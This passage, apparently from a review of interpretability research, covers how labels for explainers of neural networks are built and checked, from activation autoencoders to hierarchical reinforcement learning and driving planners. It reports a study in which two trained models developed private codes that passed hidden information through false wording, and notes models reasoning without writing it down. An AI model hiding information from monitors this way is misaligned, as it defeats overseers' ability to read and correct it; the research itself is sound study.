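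Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test and got better results. With the full training mixture, oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Li and colleagues' trained explainer averaged about 3.5% across six shuffled results for Llama. The two teams used different data and models, so I wouldn't make much of the exact difference, but broader training seems to help. The prompts contained only a name, so the oracles must have extracted some of the target's knowledge from its activations.

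A low score may also not be due entirely to the explainer. Karvonen and colleagues' target models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the activations the oracle received may not have clearly contained the knowledge.

### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid using any assumed answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They point out that supervised explainers can learn only from data where researchers can find out what an activation encodes. Their method trains a *verbaliser*, which turns an activation into a text explanation, together with a *reconstructor*, which tries to recover the activation from the text alone. The verbaliser earns a higher reward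 the closer the reconstruction is to the original.

Training still starts with assumed labels. The verbaliser produced nonsense without preparation, so the team first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This step assumes that an activation contains roughly what a summary of the text would. After it, the models accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and later training raised this to 60% to 80%. The explanations kept the style of the summaries throughout.

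The explanations also kept some of the confident tone of a summary. An explanation for text about a historical dynasty might include a false claim that the text mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims are usually wrong in their details but right about the theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens.

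Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined how false details can survive a test that rewards accurate reconstruction. The method is to change one claim in an explanation and reconstruct the activation again. If r(z) is the quality of the reconstruction from explanation z, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and z′ is the same explanation with claim c changed to something false, then

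effect of c = r(z) − r(z′).

A claim is *grounded* if its effect exceeds a small threshold. Suppose replacing the king's name with another king's lowers the quality from 0.84 to 0.83. With a threshold of 0.02, the name isn't grounded, because the reconstructor did almost as well without it.

Whether a claim is grounded is separate from whether it is true of the text, which gives four combinations.

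| | True of the text | False of the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | the reconstruction depends on a correct claim | a "private code" |
| **Not grounded** | correct, but the reconstruction doesn't need it | an invented detail that costs nothing |

Dingeto tested a publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoder's explanations reconstructed activations well, with a quality of 0.84, but only 4.2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, and 2.1% at 0.05. Reconstruction quality stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. The general topic therefore accounts for most of the score.

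These percentages are lower bounds, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The comparison between topic and details is probably more reliable. A simple classifier trained on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as well as it recovered the topic, which suggests that many of the details were no longer in the activation for the verbaliser to extract. I suspect the initial summaries contribute to the problem, because they include many details from the text whether or not the activation kept them.

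A false claim can still be grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes for which a program had a record of every fact. In all five runs of the standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes that used false wording to pass information between them. In the marketplace, one code used a detail that came later in the text than the activation, so the verbaliser could not have had access to it. When an independently trained reconstructor replaced the original, the share of claims about the coded details that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. A user who reads such a code as ordinary English is misled.

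Scoring by reconstruction can thus be circular too, because a verbaliser can score well by suiting its output to the partner that grades it. Even a claim that was both grounded and true would not establish how the target model reached its output. Dingeto uses "faithful" only for what an activation contains and explicitly leaves out whether the model goes on to use it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested that directly in a few cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, and the explanation indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, but it provides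 evidence about the model's behaviour that comparing the explanation with a summary could not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and there may be little written reasoning to check an explanation against.

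### What ideal labels can support

Ideal labels are still a good source for claims about what a system *should* do. "The car should stop because the light is red" is true even if the detector missed the light, and that may be all a learner driver or an engineer checking the specification needs to know. The label misleads when an explainer presents it as the reason the car did stop, so a developer can fix much of the problem by changing the wording.

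Training on ideal labels may also improve a system's performance, but the improvement doesn't show how the system achieves its results. In the maze experiments, training on a solver's recorded steps produced far more correct paths than training on paths alone, even when the steps belonged to a different maze. Similarly, if written reasons make a car drive better, they are worth including in its training, but a passenger still shouldn't assume that they explain the driving.

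Dingeto's remedy for unreliable explanations uses program-generated labels differently, to make the system fit them. While the target model is being trained, small added classifiers learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and the training adjusts the model to make those facts readable. In the artificial stories, separate classifiers could afterwards read the chosen facts perfectly, and newly trained verbalisers stated them correctly almost every time. The model's ordinary text prediction worsened only negligibly.

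The method carried over only partly to a small pretrained language model, Pythia-160M. Classifiers could detect the chosen facts well, but a new verbaliser stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, up from close to zero without the extra training. The classifiers were more useful as a check on the verbaliser. When Dingeto edited explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, a classifier still ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51, about chance, on the model without the extra training. This supports the claim that the model's activations contain a fact, but a later layer may still not use it, just as the planner did not use its decision.

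Accurate upstream layers can justify treating ideal labels as close enough to the truth, but only if the rule gap is also small, because upstream accuracy limits only the upstream gap. If the upstream gap is 1% and the rule gap is 15%, the total gap is at least 14%. If both are 1%, the total gap is at most 2%, and an explainer that matches 95% of ideal labels describes the behaviour correctly in at least 93% of cases. A developer who has measured both gaps and found them this small can fairly claim that the explanations are usually right under similar conditions.

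The average gap between labels and behaviour won't help an accident investigator much. With a total gap of 2%, the labels misdescribe the system's behaviour in 20 of 1,000 cases. If the labels always give the correct decision, those 20 are the cases in which the system decided wrongly, so an investigator who opens only the files on wrong decisions will find a false label in every one. The average also covers only what the labels record. If they record only decisions, a 2% gap doesn't show whether the system made the other 980 decisions for the expected reasons.

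Oh and Jin describe a similar use for explanations of scientific models. Such an explanation can't establish how nature works, but it can suggest a mechanism, which scientists then have to test by other means. An ideal label can do the same for a trained system. "It stops because the light is red" is a reasonable first hypothesis about a car built to stop at red lights, and an engineer can test it by changing the light in the detector's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder's explanations this way. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in other languages.

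Ideal labels are perhaps most useful for finding faults, if developers keep them separate from the description of what happened. In the earlier example, comparing the labels with the behaviour would flag 210 cases for an engineer to examine. It would miss the 30 in which two errors cancelled out, and any in which the system did the right thing for the wrong reason. Some of the flagged cases may also be faults in the labels, as with MindDrive's speed decisions. An explainer that has learned to reproduce the ideal label removes this evidence, because it explains a failure the same way it explains a success. Displaying "should stop for the red light" next to "no light detected" would show the engineer where to look.

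## Labels taken from what the trained system did

The simplest way to fix a label that assumes ideal upstream outputs is to recompute it from the actual ones. Other methods train the system to act as its labels describe, or replace the rule with measurements of how the system responds to changes.

### Recomputing the labels

The developer finishes training the upstream layers, runs them on every example and applies the rule to their outputs. In the missed-light case, the label changes from "stops because the light is red" to "stops because of the vehicle ahead".

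Recomputing the labels removes the upstream gap but not the rule gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, recomputed labels matched the system's behaviour 85% of the time, compared with 79% for ideal labels. For the car that detects the red light but brakes only for vehicles, recomputing doesn't change the label, because the detector's output was correct.

Running the upstream layers over a dataset once usually takes much less compute than training them. But the labels apply only to the version of the detector that produced them. If a retrained detector finds the light that the earlier version missed, the label "stops because of the vehicle ahead" may become false. The developer therefore has to recompute the labels after every retraining and record which version each set belongs to.

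Labels recomputed on the training data would hide many errors, because a network usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training data than on new data. If there is too little data to set some aside, a developer can divide it into five parts and label each part with a detector trained on the other four. The labels then contain realistic mistakes, but they come from five detectors other than the one in the car.

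### Why one set of labels may not be enough

Suppose the detector misses a red light on an empty road and the car drives through it. The recomputed label is "drives on because the road is clear". This explains the car's behavior well, but it is a bad training example because the car should have stopped.

How much harm recomputed labels do in training depends on what the decision layer receives. Say the car crosses 100 junctions, 50 of them with a red light, and the detector misses five of those lights. It then reports no red light at 55 junctions. A decision layer that receives only this report can't distinguish the five missed lights from the 50 junctions where driving on is right, so it will probably learn to drive on at all 55, whichever labels it trains on. If it also receives the camera image, ideal labels can teach it to stop at the five missed lights, while recomputed labels would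 teach it to drive through them.

Ideal labels are clearly the better training target here, but they teach the layer to depart from the rule. Each time the layer stops for a light the detector missed, it adds to the rule gap, and the recomputed label misstates what the layer did.

A developer may therefore need ideal labels to train the system's decisions and a second set, taken from the system's own outputs and actions, to train an explainer. The activity-recognition experiment kept the ideal labels, since it mixed predicted action names into the decoder's inputs but did not change the answers the decoder had to learn. Keeping two sets takes little storage, but each needs a clear name, because a column called "commentary" could hold either.

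### Labels for the situations a learner reaches

Labels collected along an expert's drives also miss the situations that a learner's own mistakes create. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with an early method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a learner on the expert's recorded actions.
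2. Let the learner act, and have the expert label every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add these labels to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

If a learner makes mistakes at a rate ε in the *expert's* states, its extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε, because one mistake can leave it in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run. If ε is instead the rate in the *learner's* own states, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the limits are 10 and 0.2. The two limits are about the same if mistakes are so hard to recover from that u is close to T.

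DAgger changes which situations receive labels, but the labels are still ideal. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert in effect judges whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. The dataset keeps only the expert's action. A developer who also stored the learner's action could directly measure the total gap between the two in the situations the system actually reaches.

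The main drawback is that the expert must be available in every round. This is laborious for a person but easy for a program such as PDM-lite. However, a privileged program's reasons would still rely on information that the learner cannot see.

### A subgoal that the robot never reached

In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error at several levels. A high level picks a subgoal, such as a position a few steps away, and a low level tries to reach it. The doubtful assumption here is that the low level always reaches the subgoal.

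*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which trains each level as if the levels below it were already optimal, so that all the levels can learn at the same time. Learning together is hard because the same subgoal can lead to different places while the low level is still changing, so the high level has trouble learning a subgoal's value.

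Suppose a robot in state S has to reach a flag. The high level picks subgoal A, the low level takes all five of its allowed actions, and the robot ends up in state B.

| | What happened | What HAC stores |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | S | S |
| Subgoal | A | B |
| State reached | B | B |
| Reward | −1, flag not reached | −1, flag not reached |

The stored record is the one HAC would have produced if the high level had picked B and an optimal low level had reached it. The reward depends only on whether the robot reached the flag, because nobody knows what route an optimal low level would have taken.

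The record is useful because it shows that the robot can get from S to B in five actions, but it misstates the decision, since the high level picked A.

The label "It was heading for A" can also be false. The high level did choose A, but the robot moved to B, and the low level may not have been responding to A. A poorly trained low level might move towards B whatever subgoal it receives. An experimenter could check by returning the robot to S, supplying a different subgoal and observing whether the robot moves differently. Until then, the most accurate label is "picked A, reached B", which includes both the choice and the result. An explainer trained only on HAC's altered records would have no examples of failed subgoals in its training data.

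### Testing what the low level can do

The altered records cover only subgoals that the robot reached in time, so the high level has no evidence about distant ones and may overrate them. Levy and colleagues therefore added *subgoal testing*. About 30% of the time, the low level follows its current policy without the random variation it normally adds to explore. If the robot then misses the subgoal, HAC stores an extra record with the original choice, A, and a penalty equal to the action limit, here −5.

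If no low level could reach a subgoal in time, penalties are the only records of it, and its estimated value falls towards −5. Testing has little effect on subgoals that the low level already reaches. Some subgoals are within reach of an optimal low level but not the current one, and their value becomes a weighted average. If the altered records imply a value of −2 and one record in five is a penalty, the average is

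(4 × (−2) + (−5)) / 5 = −2.6.

The estimate still mostly reflects an ideal low level, with a correction for the real one. *HAC Explore* (McClinton, Levy and Konidaris, 2021) describes HAC as a mixture of a "Future" problem with optimal lower levels and a "Present" problem with the current ones.

Without the tests, the high level learned to pick subgoals that the low level could not reach in time. Penalising every miss, including misses while the low level was exploring, also gave worse results. Levy and colleagues think this led the high level to pick subgoals very close to the robot.

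### Relabelling with the current low level

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach to the same problem. Their method, HIRO, replaces the subgoal in an old record with the one that would make the *current* low level most likely to repeat the recorded actions. Let aᵢ be the recorded action in state sᵢ, and μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) the action that the current low level would take there if it were pursuing subgoal g. HIRO looks for the subgoal with the smallest value of

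Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖².

Suppose the low level once made two movements of size 1.0 under subgoal A. After more training, it would respond to A with movements of 0.4 and 0.5, and to B with 0.9 and 1.1. The squared differences from the recorded movements add up to 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 for A and 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for B, so HIRO changes the subgoal in the record to B. In practice, HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in position that the robot achieved, and eight random variations on that change.

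HIRO's labels resemble recomputed labels because they come from the current trained system and go out of date when the low-level policy changes. They also differ from the historical record, since the robot made those movements under subgoal A, but HIRO labels them with B, the subgoal that would produce them today.

Nachum and colleagues found that training without relabelling could work quite well, but relabelling helped considerably on two harder tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to push a block out of its way or into a gap to make a bridge. On a simpler task, training the low level first and then freezing it worked better than relabelling. Freezing keeps the labels valid, but it hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot had to learn new movements as it went along.

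Comparisons between the two methods disagree. Levy and colleagues found that HAC clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, although HAC also had a second technique for learning from missed goals. In *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), HIRO's relabelling did better than HAC's on a U-shaped maze, and both learned faster than a version without relabelling. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (Christen, Jendele and colleagues, 2020) reports success rates of 82% for HAC and 91% for HIRO on a simple maze, and 0% and 68% on a complex one, although HIRO had the advantage of more frequent rewards there. These results concern learning speed or success, so they don't show which labels would make better explanations.

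### Training the plan to follow the decision

Developers can also keep the label unchanged and train the system to follow it. A planner trained with only one decision per scene can plan a trajectory without using the decision, so Zhang and colleagues trained Commit2Drive on several decisions per scene, each with its own trajectory.

A program starts from a recorded drive and keeps the expert's path, but changes the speed along it to produce a trajectory for every other speed decision. It excludes trajectories that would hit another road user, assuming that other road users move as they did in the recording. It also excludes decisions that break a traffic rule, such as accelerating towards a nearby red light. The remaining trajectories share the same scene, so a planner that used only the scene could match at most one of them.

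Three penalties, the *consistency losses*, then train the planner to use the decision:

- The *grounding loss* concerns the internal code that carries the decision to the planner. A small network turns this code into a series of speeds, and the loss measures how far they are from those in the example.
- The *semantic loss* checks that the speed rule would read those speeds as the intended decision.
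- The *execution loss* compares the final trajectory with the example, applies the speed rule to it, and checks its target value, such as the speed it should end at.

The checks that use the speed rule include a safety margin. If ρ is how far the speeds lie inside the boundary of the intended decision, in metres per second, the penalty is

max(0, 0.3 − ρ).

SLOW requires the speed to fall by more than 1 m/s. A fall of 1.2 m/s exceeds this threshold by 0.2 m/s but still incurs a penalty of 0.1. A fall of 0.8 m/s is 0.2 m/s short of the threshold, so ρ is −0.2 and the penalty is 0.5.

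Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time to find out which mattered:

| Version | Plan contradicts decision | Trajectory error at 3 s | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 2.0% | 1.19 m | 76.5 |
| No consistency losses | 8.0% | 1.21 m | 75.6 |
| Decision passed as a bare index | 15.0% | 1.22 m | 75.2 |
| No alternative decisions | 25.0% | 1.20 m | 73.6 |

The alternatives made the largest difference to whether the plan followed the decision, but almost none to the trajectory error. A developer who checked only how closely the model imitated the expert would have missed the problem. The full version also had the highest driving score, so consistency didn't make the driving worse.

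Most of the work is in building the alternatives, which is manageable for four speed decisions but would be harder for a long written explanation. The method also doesn't check the reasons given for a decision, and a planner can follow "stop" perfectly even when the stated reason is false. Replanning can still change the motion later.

If a planner follows the decisions it is given, developers can use rules to make some of those decisions directly. Zhang and colleagues added two rules to Commit2Drive without retraining it, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions. When either rule applies, its output replaces the language model's decision. The recomputed label is then the same as the decision, so any rule gap must come from the planner. The rules took 5.4 milliseconds per decision instead of 35.5, but the driving score on ten routes fell slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57. The rules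 also rely on the car's own perception, so they would not stop the car for a light that its detector missed.

### Training explainers on measured effects

If a layer doesn't follow the rule, neither an ideal nor a recomputed label will reliably describe it, but an experiment can still supply a label. In the missed-light case, deleting the vehicle from the detector's output would give the label "would have driven on without the vehicle ahead".

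Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers on labels taken from what a model did. In one experiment, they gave the language model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", then removed the hint and ran the model again. The label recorded whether the answer changed and what it became.

In a second experiment, they replaced some of the model's activations for a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded the effect on the answer. They balanced both datasets so that roughly half the changes affected the answer. The explainers then learned to predict the results without running the experiments.

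| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of swapping activations, exactly right | Effect of removing the hint, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases. Training improved predictions greatly, especially when the explainer was a copy of the model it explained. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage of using a copy to privileged access to the model's workings.

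The explainer relied on the particular activation less than one might expect. When the researchers trained it without that input, its score on the swapping test fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, so it could predict most outcomes from the prompt and the location of the swap. A similar shortcut was a serious problem for explainers scored on assumed answers. It matters less here because the correct answer comes from an experiment on the target model, so an explainer would score lower if its predictions didn't reflect the model's real responses.

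The study's third kind of label was less direct. A *feature* is a direction in a model's activations that responds to certain text. Its label is a short description that another language model wrote after reading examples of that text. A judge model scored the trained explainer's descriptions an average of 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to these labels. The researchers then examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero.

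| Cause of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous or incorrect label | 43.5% |
| Mistake by the explainer | about 27% |
| Feature active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| Mistake by the judge | 11% |

One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its label described technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. In a separate test of how well descriptions predict where a feature is active, the explainer's descriptions scored 45.1 and the original labels 43.3, so an explainer can do slightly better than the labels it learned from. But the error analysis covered only zero scores, so it missed any cases where the explainer repeated a bad label and scored high. Overall, the bad labels could have raised or lowered the explainer's measured accuracy.

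Each measured label requires at least one extra run of the model, and the labels go out of date when the model changes. A trained explainer reduces the number of experiments needed. With 0.8% of the feature data, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the test. Li, Guo and colleagues still advise checking its explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

### Explanations that have to pass an audit

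A language model can turn an accurate measurement into a false explanation by adding details when it writes it up. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, guarded against this by auditing every training text. Their upstream model estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. A statistical method splits each estimate into a baseline, contributions from the student's characteristics, and an unexplained remainder. For one student, the baseline (the average effect for all students) was 0.2289, the contributions totalled −0.0340, and the remainder was 0.0201, which gives an estimate of 0.2150. The contributions came from the type of school, mathematics achievement, family background, the student's expectations, and an interaction between achievement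 and school climate.

A language model turned these numbers into prose. A program accepted the text only if the sum was correct, each cited characteristic appeared with its value and contribution, and every number in it came from the calculation. The researchers then trained a small language model on the accepted texts to produce the estimate and explanation from a student's record alone. Generating about 7,300 texts cost under $4, and training took around 35 minutes on a laptop.

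On 1,834 new students, 98.8% of the small model's explanations passed the audit without repair. But here the audit compares the prose with the calculation the small model itself wrote, which may differ from the upstream model's. The two models' estimates correlated at only 0.71, and their most important reason matched for 80.6% of students. The small model recommended the course to every student, including 34 whom the upstream model advised against it.

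Pan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true effects. They trained the small model once from those true effects and once from an ordinary statistical estimate of them.

| Result for the small model | Trained from true effects | Trained from estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true effects | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Cited characteristics that did not alter the effect | 0% | 26% |
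| Explanations that passed the audit | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The pass rate was the same, although about a quarter of the reasons in the second column were wrong. In another version of the simulation, the treatment harmed only about 3% of people, and the small model trained from estimates recommended it to all of those it harmed. The upstream model had already recommended it to 92.6% of them. An explanation that repeats the upstream model's mistakes may describe that model accurately, but a student choosing a course also needs to know whether the estimate is right, and the audit doesn't test that.
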